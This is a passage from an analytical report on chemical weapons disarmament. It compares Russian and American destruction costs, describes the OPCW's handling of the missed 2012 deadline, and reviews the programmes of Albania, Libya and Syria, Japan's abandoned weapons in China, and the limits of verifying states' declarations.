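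Part of the gap in cost per tonne comes from the size of the depots. The average Russian depot held about 5,700 tonnes and the average American one about 3,200, so Russia could spread the fixed cost of each plant over more agent. Russia's plants cost about $2 billion each, compared with $3.3 billion in the United States. The last two American sites also raise the US average. The first seven cost $0.6 million per tonne, less than twice the Russian figure.

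### How far can the costs be compared?

Wages were much lower in Russia than in the United States, so the same number of workers cost far fewer dollars. Exchange rates also do not reflect what a rouble could buy inside Russia. A country with American wages could not expect to match Russia's cost per tonne by copying its methods.

The two governments also paid for different things. Russia spent about 11.5 billion roubles, or 3 to 4 per cent of the total, on public works near the depots. According to Kremlin.ru's *Chemical disarmament completed in Russia* (2017), a transcript of Putin's video conference on the last day of destruction, this paid for more than 400 residential buildings, 20 schools and kindergartens, 14 hospitals and 640 kilometres of gas pipeline. The government built them partly to win local support. Until 1993 the 800 residents of the village next to the Shchuchye depot had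 not known that it held chemical weapons. But in 2005 GAO's auditors found that the government had run a new gas main through the town of Shchuchye without connecting it to people's homes as promised, and most residents could not afford a connection.

American environmental and operating rules probably made plants slower to start and more expensive to run. Russia had such rules too. A Russian regulator carried out a surprise audit at Shchuchye in November 2005 and found missing permits, licences and safety reviews, and new electrical codes forced the builders to stop work on one building and redesign it. But Russia had nothing like the dispute over incineration that delayed five American sites for years.

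The largest known omission from the Russian total is the cost of treating waste. The first stage left tens of thousands of tons of toxic liquid, by Walker's estimate, and some of it still needed treatment when Russia announced that it had finished. The American total includes an estimate for treating waste and closing the last two plants. The Russian total of 330 billion roubles covers spending only up to March 2017, before the work at Kizner was complete and before most of the clean-up.

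The Russian figures are also hard to check. At the video conference in September 2017, industry minister Denis Manturov put federal spending on the plants at almost 300 billion roubles, but he did not explain how this related to Babich's larger figure. Neither official broke his total down by plant or by year. Even at Shchuchye, where the two governments were building side by side, American officials found Russia's construction schedules too vague to measure progress.

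Babich also told Putin that there had been no accidents at any Russian plant. That would be remarkable, since GAO's reports on the American programme describe leaks, fires and a worker's exposure to nerve agent. But the claim came from the official in charge, and the OPCW inspectors were at the plants to verify destruction, not to audit safety or spending. They confirmed the tonnage destroyed at all seven plants, so that figure is the best-supported part of the Russian record.

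### Completion and conversion

On 27 September 2017, Putin gave the order by video link to Kizner to destroy Russia's last declared chemical munition, a shell or warhead filled with VX. A machine drilled into it, turned it upside down to drain the agent and rinsed it with a decontaminating solution. Workers then heated the casing and crushed it. OPCW (2017) confirmed the same day that Russia had destroyed its full declared stockpile.

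Putin said that Russia had finished three years ahead of its 2020 target. Babich had earlier described completion in 2017 as one year ahead, according to Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons*. Russia was early only by a schedule it had adopted after falling behind, and it finished more than five years after the final extended deadline.

Manturov then set out plans for the Pochep and Maradykovsky plants to make pharmaceuticals and chemicals. Kizner would make gunpowder and explosives, allowing the government to close a gunpowder factory in the centre of Kazan. Kambarka, Gorny, Shchuchye and Leonidovka would treat hazardous industrial waste. Russia produced about 400,000 tonnes a year of the two most dangerous classes of this waste and didn't have enough capacity to neutralise it. Private companies would run these four plants under concessions, which required changes to the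 law.

The government had to decontaminate any plant before handing it over. It set aside 5.3 billion roubles for this in 2018, about $80 million at 66 roubles to the dollar, and was preparing a separate clean-up programme for 2019 to 2024.

Russia was burning some of the leftover liquid at the plants and storing the bitumen mixture from Shchuchye retrievably in bunkers. At Gorny and Kambarka, it planned to recover arsenic from the neutralised blister agent for industrial use. In December 2019, more than two years after the ceremony at Kizner, Walker reported that some of the liquid still needed final treatment.

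## What happened when the final deadline was missed?

On 8 December 2006 the OPCW's Conference extended the deadlines for Russia and the United States to destroy their Category 1 weapons from April 2007 to 29 April 2012, the latest date the Convention allows. Both countries missed it, as did Libya. The member states had agreed on their response five months before the deadline. They kept the deadline unchanged, accused nobody of a violation and put the three countries under closer supervision until they finished.

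### The extensions of December 2006

The Conference had granted both large possessors an extension "in principle" in October 2003, without setting new dates. In April 2006 the United States applied for a specific date. Its *Request for Establishment of a Revised Date for the Phase 4 Deadline* reported that the country had destroyed 36.4 per cent of its declared stockpile since the treaty took effect. The request was for 29 April 2012, but officials added that they did not expect to meet that date.

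The attached timetable scheduled 6,522 tonnes, nearly a quarter of the stockpile, for destruction from 2013 to 2017. Officials had looked for ways to speed up the work but found no combination that would meet the deadline. They suggested that the Executive Council might want to decide closer to the deadline how to handle the delay. A few weeks later, an American delegate told the OPCW that 2012 remained the goal, in a statement carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

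The United States asked for a date it did not expect to meet because the Convention allowed no later one. The Conference knew this when it agreed. The OPCW's *Request by the United States of America for Establishment of a Revised Date* (2006) sets out the conditions, which were mostly about information. The United States had to report every 90 days and keep submitting its annual plans and reports, and the Council had to review its progress. The Conference also specified that the extension did not affect the duty to finish within 15 years.

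The OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date for Completion* (2006) listed no conditions for Russia's extension, though the Conference recalled that the same reporting rule applied. On the same day the Conference gave Russia until 31 December 2009 to destroy 45 per cent of its Category 1 weapons, according to the OPCW's *Proposal for a Date for the Completion of Phase 3* (2006), which left 28 months for the other 55 per cent. Defense Environment Alert, an American trade newsletter, reported that members had attached an additional inspection requirement to the extensions and that neither country was likely to meet its new deadline.

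Five years later, the forecast had proved right. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, reported in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) that possessor states had destroyed 49,302 of 69,429 declared tonnes of Category 1 weapons, or 71 per cent, up eight percentage points in a year.

Russia held most of the chemical weapons that remained. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in the American Journal of International Law, Russia had destroyed about 60 per cent of its stockpile by the end of 2011 and the United States about 90 per cent. That left Russia with about 16,000 tonnes, more than five times as much as the United States.

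### What could the OPCW do?

Members discussed the problem for almost two years, under three successive chairs of the Executive Council. They had four broad options: change the deadline, declare the late states non-compliant, refer the matter to the United Nations, or supervise the remaining work without doing any of these.

Changing the deadline would have been difficult. Under Article XV of the Convention, a formal amendment fails if a single member votes against it. A simpler procedure exists for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, one of which contains the fifteen-year limit. But if any member objects to the Council's recommendation on such a change, the Conference has to decide. In 2010 the Conference had also warned against any action leading to "rewriting" or "reinterpreting" the treaty. An extension beyond 2012 would have done that and suggested to other states that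 the treaty's outer limits were negotiable.

The treaty does not settle who can find a member in non-compliance. The United States had long held that each member judges compliance for itself, while some developing countries had wanted an international body to decide, and the treaty's compromise wording supports either reading. If the Conference had declared the United States in violation, American lawyers could have disputed its authority to do so.

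Before the Conference can penalize a state by suspending its rights under Article XII, the Council must also have asked the state to correct the problem within a set time, and the state must have failed to do so. The Council was already discussing the expected delays as a compliance concern, but it never made that request. The request would have been hard to frame, since nobody thought the United States or Russia could finish by April 2012 whatever the Council asked.

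The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but Russia and the United States are permanent members with a veto. A referral could therefore have embarrassed them, but it could hardly have led to sanctions. Üzümcü told a committee of the UN General Assembly how the OPCW was preparing for the missed deadline, which brought the matter some publicity without formally accusing anyone.

The remaining option was supervision. The OPCW already had inspectors at the plants and received regular reports from all three states, so it could build on arrangements that worked.

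### The decision of December 2011

The Conference adopted its solution on 1 December 2011 as decision C-16/DEC.11, published as the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). If the Director-General reported that the three states had missed the deadline, they would have to complete destruction "in the shortest time possible", under the same verification as before and still at their own expense. The Conference added the following measures:

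| Who | Task | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Each late state | Submit a detailed plan with a planned completion date | Once, immediately after the deadline |
| Each late state | Report to the Council and brief it in a closed meeting, including on efforts to speed up | Every regular Council session |
| Director-General | Report on progress, using the inspectors' own information, and on whether efforts to solve problems were working | Every regular Council session, and yearly to the Conference |
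| Conference | Review progress in a special meeting, after reports and briefings from the late states | Every year |
| Review Conference | Carry out a comprehensive review | Whenever it met |
| Council delegation | Visit plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament | Yearly, alternating between Russia and the United States; every two years in Libya |

Each plan had to list the destruction plants and the types and quantities of weapons the state intended to destroy each year. Other members could then compare the state's progress with its schedule and check its reports against the Director-General's. The visits also let foreign diplomats meet the legislators and officials who controlled the money.

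The weak point was the completion date, which each state chose for itself and the Council only had to "consider and note". The decision required states to take "appropriate measures" to meet the date but attached no consequence to missing it. The Council emphasised when it approved the draft that the timeline was not open-ended, but a state could still name a date more than a decade away.

The Conference did not extend the deadline in its decision. It recalled that further extensions "are not possible" and referred throughout to 29 April 2012 as the final date. It also did not find a violation, and the words "violation" and "non-compliance" do not appear in the decision. The Conference noted the three states' commitment to finishing and attributed their "inability" to meet the deadline to reasons unrelated to that commitment. The three states were still bound by a deadline that was about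 to pass, and the Conference avoided saying whether missing it would put them in non-compliance.

The Council had approved the draft on 24 November by 39 votes to one, with one member absent. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011), the Conference then adopted it by 101 votes to one. Iran cast the only vote against both times. OPCW members normally decide by consensus, so holding a vote was unusual.

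The Council met on 1 May 2012, two days after the deadline. The Director-General reported that Libya, Russia and the United States had all missed it. The Council expressed "concern", as the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Eighth Session of the Executive Council* (2012) records, and noted the three plans. Destruction of the chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China had also missed the deadline, and the Council had already agreed on a separate plan for those weapons.

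### Iran's objection

Iran wanted the Conference to recognise the delay as non-compliance and report it to the United Nations as a threat to international peace. It also wanted a very short time limit for destroying the remaining weapons, and a special conference to review progress.

The Iranian ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. He accused Washington of setting a bad precedent and trying to establish a discriminatory system, but did not mention Russia, which had far more left to destroy. The American ambassador, Robert Mikulak, dismissed the speech as a "political rant" and its claims as "patently false".

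Mikulak had made a fuller defence the day before in his *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* (2011). He reported that the United States had destroyed more than 89 per cent of its Category 1 weapons and spent an estimated $23.7 billion. It had submitted 90-day reports for five and a half years and invited Council members to inspect its plants. He conceded that the draft decision had "many shortcomings" but called it "a precarious balance of interests and concerns".

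Sergey Batsanov, the former chief Soviet and Russian negotiator of the Convention, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons. That is plausible, since Iran said nothing about Russia. But a political motive would not make Iran's legal argument wrong, and Mikulak's figures did not change the fact that the United States had accepted a binding date and was going to miss it. Iran's complaint about the time limit also had some merit, since the Conference had asked each state to set its own.

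Its other demands would have achieved less. The United States would have missed a very short deadline too, because it had not yet finished building its last two plants. Reporting the delay as a threat to peace would have been hard to justify given the evidence that both large stockpiles were shrinking.

Iran stayed in the treaty and took part in its work. During the same session, members elected it to another term on the Executive Council.

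### A procedure the treaty did not contain

The 2014 article classifies the decision as an informal non-compliance procedure. The term comes from environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In these procedures, members try to bring a late state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. A state can start one itself by admitting that it cannot meet an obligation despite its best efforts. The usual response is a plan and regular progress reports, often with some help.

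Russia had been through a similar process under the Montreal Protocol. In 1994 it asked the other members for a grace period, and they treated the request as an admission that it would miss its deadline, which started the non-compliance procedure. They agreed on measures a few weeks before the deadline passed. In 2011 the OPCW also acted before anyone was late, after the possessor states themselves warned that they would miss the deadline.

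The comparison is close, but there are three differences. First, the Convention contains no such procedure, so the Conference had to rely on its general powers to oversee the treaty and promote compliance. Second, the late states received no new right to financial help and had to keep paying their own costs, although in March 2012 the Council urged members to assist Libya. Third, the OPCW skipped the step of formally declaring a state non-compliant, which a committee under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, takes before it imposes measures.

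The article is by a participant in the Convention's negotiations from March 1991 to September 1992, who recalls no discussion of a non-compliance procedure. The negotiators may have thought the rule on extensions already covered late destruction, but it did so only up to 2012.

The Conference had once before used its general powers to do something the treaty did not specifically provide for, when it dismissed the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, in 2002. An international tribunal later set the dismissal aside because he had not received a fair hearing, but it accepted that the Conference had broad authority over matters within the Convention's scope. This gives some support to the view that the Conference could lawfully create the 2011 arrangements.

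The United States could have argued that it had a legal excuse for missing the deadline, because its delays followed from the Convention's rule that safety comes first. It is unclear whether that rule overrides the deadline, and American delegates did not explicitly make the argument in 2011.

Libya could have pleaded force majeure, the rule that excuses a state when events outside its control make compliance impossible. A heating unit at its destruction plant failed in February 2011, then UN sanctions blocked the replacement part and civil war broke out. Russia had no comparable excuse, because its delays came largely from starting late and running short of money. On the legal point alone, Iran's case was therefore strongest against Russia, which Iran did not name.

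### Did the late states keep their new promises?

The planned completion dates below come from an address by Üzümcü in May 2012, which the 2014 article cites.

| State | Date promised in 2012 | Actual completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | December 2015 | 27 September 2017 | About 21 months late |
| United States | September 2023 | 7 July 2023 | About 12 weeks early |
| Libya | December 2016 | Category 1 in 2014; remaining precursors in late 2017 | Category 1 early; precursors about a year late |

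Russia missed its date by the most, but by the end of 2015 only one of its seven plants, Kizner, still had weapons to destroy. Russia later moved its target to 2020, and the 2011 decision did not stop states from replacing one planned date with another.

When Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, it received widespread praise from the OPCW and several member states despite the delay, according to *Russia & Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Patil, 2017).

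The United States kept its promise to the OPCW to finish by September 2023, but it had given itself much more time. The date came from the schedule that the ACWA programme had approved in March 2012, so the promise committed the United States only to what it already planned to do. Meeting that date was still not easy after the long stoppage at Pueblo. The international commitment may have helped the programme to recover, but Congress's own deadline fell only three months later, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

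By November 2019, the United States was the only one of the three countries still presenting its plans to the Conference. Earlier briefings had usually been closed, but the American delegation chose an open session, according to the CWC CSP-24 Report's *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership* (2019), one of a series of daily accounts of OPCW meetings.

### Good faith or power?

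The Convention survived even though Russia and the United States, the two members with the largest declared stockpiles, missed its main deadline. One explanation is that other members believed both countries were sincerely trying to finish. Another is that the two countries were too powerful to punish.

There was good evidence that both governments sincerely intended to disarm. They were spending billions of dollars, and inspectors lived beside the plants and counted what went in. In 2011 the Director-General reported that the inspectors' data agreed with what the late states had declared. The United States had been open about its likely delay since 2006. The CWC Review Conference Report's *The Third CWC Review Conference* (2013), written for a network of non-governmental groups, reports that most governments at the April 2013 treaty review attributed the overruns to technical and economic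 problems, not to unwillingness to disarm.

The voting record supports this explanation too. Cuba, China, India and Pakistan voted for the draft in the Council, as did most of America's allies there. Russia, the United States and Libya voted on their own case, but without them the result would still have been 36 to one. Batsanov saw a "mature attitude" among countries with "different degrees of love and hate" for the two large possessors.

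The OPCW was no harder on weak states that were late, which suggests that power was not the main reason for leniency. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes to destroy, missed its April 2007 deadline. It notified the Council two days beforehand, never applied for an extension and finished that July. The Conference imposed no penalty, and the 2011 decision even listed Albania among the states that had completed destruction "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention".

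Libya was also weak, and its case looked worse because, days before the vote, its new government declared chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi's government had concealed from the OPCW. The Conference still gave Libya the same terms as Russia and the United States. Members had reason to treat the new government as cooperative because it had reported the weapons itself.

Members punished Syria, a state they did not trust. In April 2021 the Conference used Article XII to suspend some of Syria's rights, after OPCW investigators had concluded that Syrian forces used chemical weapons while Syria was a member. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Using chemical weapons is far more serious than missing a deadline, so the comparison is imperfect. But together with the cases of Albania and Libya, it suggests that a state's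 conduct mattered more than its strength when members decided whom to punish.

Effective action by the Security Council was still unlikely because Russia and the United States could veto it, and no other state could have forced them to destroy their weapons faster. Penalties might even have slowed the work by giving opponents in Moscow or Washington a reason to cut its funding. Members therefore had a practical interest in accepting the two countries' assurances, whether or not they fully believed them.

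Neither Russia nor the United States stopped destroying its declared stockpile or expelled the inspectors, so the OPCW never had to decide how to respond to a powerful state that openly refused to finish.

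## Why did other states' arsenals take anywhere from months to decades?

The six smaller possessor states took very different amounts of time. Albania destroyed its stockpile in five months. During a civil war, Syria shipped about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals abroad within nine months of the OPCW's order to give them up. Libya took ten years to destroy 26 tonnes of its most dangerous weapons. Japan declared no stockpile, but it is still digging up shells its army left in China in 1945.

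### Albania, South Korea and India

Albania had just over 16 tonnes of agent in 746 canisters and vials, according to the US Army research centre ECBC (2014), which worked on the project to destroy it. The American and Albanian defence ministries agreed to this in December 2004. Tirana Times reports that a German company, Eisenmann, designed the plant and that a Pentagon agency managed the project. The plant was built beside the store so that nobody had to transport the agent.

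Albania destroyed its stockpile between 1 February and 11 July 2007, finishing about ten weeks after its deadline. Preparation had taken more than two years. At the outset, the US expected to spend about $20 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Albania to Receive Nunn-Lugar Assistance*. That is $1.25 million a tonne, slightly more than the average for the American stockpile, although Albania had no rockets or shells to take apart.

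South Korea had about 600 tonnes and India more than 1,000. In December 2006 the Conference extended South Korea's deadline to 31 December 2008 and India's to 28 April 2009. The OPCW's *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006) records South Korea's extension without naming the country, and its *Request by India for an Extension of the Deadline* (2006) records India's. South Korea finished in 2008 and India in 2009.

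Neither country had much more agent than the smallest of the first seven American sites, yet both took longer than the ten years the Convention allowed. South Korea's request for secrecy makes it hard to say why.

### Libya's 26 tonnes

Libya joined the Convention in 2004 and started quickly. The US State Department helped it prepare its declaration, and NTI records that OPCW inspectors watched it destroy all its declared unfilled munitions. The mustard agent was harder to destroy because it needed a special plant, whose heating unit failed in February 2011, shortly before the civil war.

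Libya's deadline moved more than once. The Conference made a decision on it in December 2009. Libya then asked for more time, and the Executive Council considered the request in May 2011, during the war. On 29 November the Conference extended the deadline to 29 April 2012 and asked Libya to destroy its Category 2 weapons by the same date (OPCW, *Extension of the Final Deadline for the Destruction by Libya*, 2011). Two days later, the Conference adopted arrangements for states that would miss that date, including Libya.

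The new government finished destroying the Category 1 weapons in 2014. It sent the last precursor chemicals to Germany, where destruction ended in late 2017.

The war explains only part of the delay, because Libya had already been a member for seven years when the heating unit failed. Albania had a similar amount of agent and also received American help, but needed less than three years. One difference is that the Pentagon ran the Albanian project itself, while Libya was responsible for its own and received less help.

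### How Syria's chemicals left the country

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened military action, and Syria agreed to join the Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a plan for this on 27 September. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118 (Trapp 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). A joint OPCW-UN mission worked in Syria from October 2013 until September 2014.

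The plan called for eliminating Syria's entire chemical weapons programme by mid-2014. Nobody could build a destruction plant that quickly in a country at war, so the chemicals had to be shipped abroad. Article I of the Convention forbids states to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, but Resolution 2118 authorised other countries to remove and destroy Syria's.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | Inspectors start work in Syria |
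| 6 October 2013 | Syrian personnel start destroying warheads, bombs, and mixing and filling equipment |
| 31 October 2013 | Syria meets the deadline for destroying its declared production equipment |
| 15 November 2013 | The Executive Council adopts detailed requirements for destroying the chemicals |
| Early February 2014 | Target date for the last declared chemicals to leave Syria |
| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave the port of Latakia |
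| August 2014 | The US ship Cape Ray finishes neutralising the most dangerous chemicals |
| 2015 | Plants on land finish destroying the rest |

Syria got rid of its equipment on time, but its last chemicals left the country more than four months late. They went to the ship *Cape Ray* and to commercial plants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Vermont Public's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Ships Last Declared Chemicals Out of Syria* (2014). This covered only what Syria had declared, and the OPCW is still trying to establish what the declaration left out.

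The Cape Ray was a cargo ship from the US reserve fleet. The order to use a ship came in November 2013, and by the end of January 2014 the Cape Ray was on its way to the Mediterranean with destruction equipment and a trained team on board, according to DVIDS. It then waited in Spain for months because the chemicals were still in Syria.

The ship carried two portable neutralisation systems. The core of each fits into two shipping containers, according to a Pentagon official in DVIDS's *Pentagon Official Reviews Success in Counter-WMD Program*. When the Pentagon paid for the equipment, it did not know whether the work would take place in Syria or a neighbouring country such as Jordan.

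The main cargo was 581 tonnes of methylphosphonyl difluoride, a liquid used to make sarin. The crew took it on board around the start of July and had neutralised it all by mid-August, according to Marine Link's *US Ship 'Cape Ray' Neutralizes Syrian Sarin* (2014). Tooele, the largest American plant, would have needed almost nine months to destroy the same weight at its average rate. But Tooele had to open munitions and handle finished nerve agent, while the Cape Ray received a precursor in bulk. As at Blue Grass, neutralisation left liquid waste, which the ship delivered to Finland and Germany for disposal.

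The speed of the operation also depended on work done before anyone had agreed to it. Bleek's academic study traces the operation's diplomatic, technical and procedural foundations to an American government effort in the year before the Ghouta attack. Counting that year, the removal took closer to two years than nine months.

Foreign governments bore much of the cost, although the Convention normally requires the possessor state to pay. The United States provided the Cape Ray and its equipment, and more than 30 countries and organisations contributed money or practical help. Much of this help came as ships, containers and staff rather than money, so any cost per tonne would be too rough to compare with the American figures.

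### The weapons Japan left in China

The Convention has separate rules for chemical weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other's consent. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*, the abandoning state must supply all the money, experts and equipment, and the host state must provide "appropriate cooperation".

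Nobody knew how many weapons there were. Joint surveys by Japan and China led to an estimate of about 700,000, according to FAS's *Budget for the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1999). The largest burial site is at Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. The declared figure for that site was 300,000 to 400,000, but Japan now thinks the site held 100,000 to 200,000, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's progress report *ハルバ嶺事業* (2026).

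Japan had the same deadline as the possessor states, April 2007, and the OPCW extended it to April 2012. The OPCW then approved plans that ran to 2016, 2022 and 2027. The totals below come from a progress report by Japan's Cabinet Office, *遺棄化学兵器処理事業の進捗状況について* (2026). They are for Japanese fiscal years, which end in March, so the figures for 2016 and 2022 include three extra months.

| Target date | Items destroyed by about then |
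|---|---|
| April 2007 | 0 |
| April 2012 | 35,203 |
| End of 2016 | 45,624 |
| End of 2022 | 65,894 |
| End of 2027 | 149,378 by March 2026 |

Japan destroyed more weapons in the three years to March 2026 than in the previous thirteen. Most of the increase came from Haerbaling, where larger detonation chambers began operating in October 2022.

The number of known weapons is growing too. Japan had declared 127,425 items by the end of August 2024 and 183,133 by the end of February 2026, according to *Statement* (Michii, 2026), an address by Japan's ambassador to the OPCW. By the end of March, nearly 34,000 recovered items were waiting to be destroyed.

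In 1999 Japanese officials expected the work to cost 200 to 300 billion yen, according to The Japan Times' *Tokyo steps up wartime weapon disposal plan* (1999). By March 2026 Japan had spent 586.6 billion yen, or about $4.9 billion at 120 yen to the dollar. It spent about 73 billion yen of this in the eleven years before it destroyed its first item, in 2010. Including the cost of finding and digging up the weapons, Japan has spent roughly $33,000 for each item destroyed so far, compared with about $9,000 per munition at Pueblo and about $73,000 at Blue Grass.

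### Why is the work in China so slow?

Japan's *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Project in China* (2024) lists practical reasons why the work is slow. The weapons lie in mountains, riverbeds and cities, often in unknown places, and most are badly corroded or bent. Many sites in the north close for the winter. The destruction total did not change in the two months to the end of March 2026, because the chambers at Haerbaling run only from April to December.

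Workers at Haerbaling have to dig out the shells by hand, one at a time. Officials once hoped to automate this but could not, according to the minutes of a Japanese Cabinet Office expert panel, *第２６回遺棄化学兵器処理事業に関する有識者会議* (2026). In May 2026 a corroded shell leaked and injured a member of the team.

Japan also depends on China for sites, transport, explosives, security and permits. The pandemic stopped work at Haerbaling from early 2020 until May 2021. Japan could not obtain land for a planned destruction site at Xinzhou and had to move the project to Taiyuan, which delayed completion there from 2025 to 2027.

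The two governments disagree about who is responsible for the delays. At a meeting in The Hague in November 2026, Chinese diplomats said Japan had missed four deadlines and cut this year's budget for the work by 22 per cent, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. They called on Japan to provide accurate information on burial sites. Japan says it has handed over all the information it has. A former head of the Japanese programme told the expert panel that he believed China had information about burial sites and had been reluctant to share it.

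Japan could not control the pandemic or the supply of land, but the jump in output after 2022 suggests that it could have gone faster if it had installed larger equipment earlier.

Whether Japan can clear Haerbaling by the end of 2027 depends on how many shells are still in the ground. Workers had dug up 100,163 by March 2026. They plan to stop digging in September 2027 and, at last year's pace, could recover a little over 40,000 more by then. That would be enough if the site originally held 140,000 items, but far too few if it held 190,000.

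Work elsewhere will continue even if Japan clears Haerbaling on time. The 2027 target does not cover weapons recovered at other sites since the start of 2023. At Liaoyuan, where two tanks hold a large quantity of agent, full-scale recovery will not begin before 2027. Japanese officials told the panel that they could not yet give an end date for the programme.

### Which differences mattered?

| Case | Amount | Form | Movement | Who paid | Duration |
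|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tonnes | Canisters and vials | Stayed at the store | Mainly the United States | December 2004 to July 2007 |
| Libya, Category 1 | About 26 tonnes | Mostly bulk mustard | Stayed in Libya | Libya, with foreign help | 2004 to 2014 |
| Syria | 1,308 tonnes | Mostly bulk precursors | Shipped abroad | Largely foreign governments | September 2013 to 2015 |
| Japanese weapons in China | 183,241 items recovered by March 2026 | Corroded munitions, many still buried | Moved within China | Japan | 2000 to the present |

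Stockpile size is a poor guide to how long these smaller programmes took. Syria had 50 times as much material as Libya's Category 1 stockpile, but its chemicals were gone in about a fifth of the time. A larger stockpile takes longer to process at a given plant, but for a small one, preparation takes most of the time.

There is better evidence that the form of the weapons mattered, because the same pattern appears within countries. In the United States, Aberdeen had three times as much agent as Blue Grass, all of it in bulk containers, and emptied them in under three years, while Blue Grass needed four years for its rockets and shells. Russia began with its bulk tanks. Bulk storage does not guarantee speed, though, as Libya's mustard shows.

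In China, the weapons also had to be found and recovered, which the possessor states mostly did not have to do. Japan destroyed 35,681 items at Nanjing between 2010 and 2012 with mobile equipment. Destroying that many took more than ten years at Haerbaling, where the shells were still underground. The difference was partly due to equipment, since Haerbaling had a backlog of recovered shells until the larger chambers arrived.

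Permission to move the chemicals clearly helped in Syria, where the alternative was to build a plant in a war zone. Libya's last precursors were also shipped to a country that could destroy them. In both cases, the main benefit was access to existing equipment and plants. The United States banned moving chemical weapons between its states, which ruled out this shortcut, but for years it had few finished plants to send them to anyway.

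Outside money is less closely linked to speed. It paid for the quick programmes in Albania and Syria, but Libya also had foreign help and still took a decade. Japan has paid for all the work in China, which is still unfinished. A lack of money can stop a programme, as it did in Russia's early years, but the smaller cases give little reason to think that more money alone would make one fast.

The effect of urgency is the hardest to isolate. Syria was the only one of these states to disarm under a threat of military attack, but it also had bulk chemicals, permission to export them, foreign money and ready-to-use equipment. With only one such case, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Urgency probably helped to secure the permission and the money, but the chemicals still reached Latakia late. The United States also tried to speed up destruction after September 2001, and got quick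 results only at sites with bulk agent.

Having the equipment ready may have saved the most time. The Americans fitted out the Cape Ray in less than three months because they had already developed its neutralisation system. At Blue Grass, which used new technology, the main plant began destroying weapons almost 14 years after construction started.

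## What does "declared stockpiles destroyed" leave out?

According to the OPCW website, 100 per cent of the stockpiles "declared by possessor States" have been destroyed. That figure excludes any weapons the states did not declare, and the OPCW says Syria's declaration was incomplete.

The figure also excludes states outside the Convention. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which would be more than any member declared except Russia and the United States.

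### Why is completeness so hard to check?

To confirm that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, inspectors had to account for a known number of munitions from seven known depots. If a munition went missing, two counts would not match.

To confirm that a declaration is complete, inspectors would have to show that there are no undeclared weapons anywhere in the country. Finding one suspected site empty proves little, because the weapons could be at another.

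Inspectors can look for inconsistencies by comparing the agent a state says it made with the ingredients it bought and the capacity of its plants. They also take samples, read production records and interview former staff. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but a consistent declaration can still leave things out, especially if the state wrote its records to match.

Two of the eight possessor states, Libya and Syria, hid weapons from the OPCW. In both cases, a new government helped expose the weapons after the old one fell. Outsiders have never had comparable access to the archives of Russia, the United States, India or South Korea, so nobody can judge as confidently whether their declarations were complete.

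### Syria's missing weapons

Other countries have destroyed all the chemicals that Syria declared and shipped abroad in 2014. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But they began to doubt the declaration in 2014, and Syria amended it repeatedly as they asked questions. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues raised since 2014, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

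Meanwhile, President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, as *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts. They attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017. A year later, a chlorine attack hit Douma, near Damascus. The United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

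A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. It concluded that the sarin was most likely made with methylphosphonyl difluoride from Syria's original stockpile. Syria was supposed to have given up all of this chemical in 2014, so it had apparently kept some.

Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, used for example to treat water, and a state can legally own large amounts of it. It becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to use it as one, so destroying Syria's declared stockpile could not have prevented the chlorine attacks.

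Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in November 2017. In June 2018, the Conference told the OPCW to identify the perpetrators itself. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reviews progress on that decision. The OPCW's new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. It later reached the same conclusion about chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

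In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria declared neither, and the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

### After Assad

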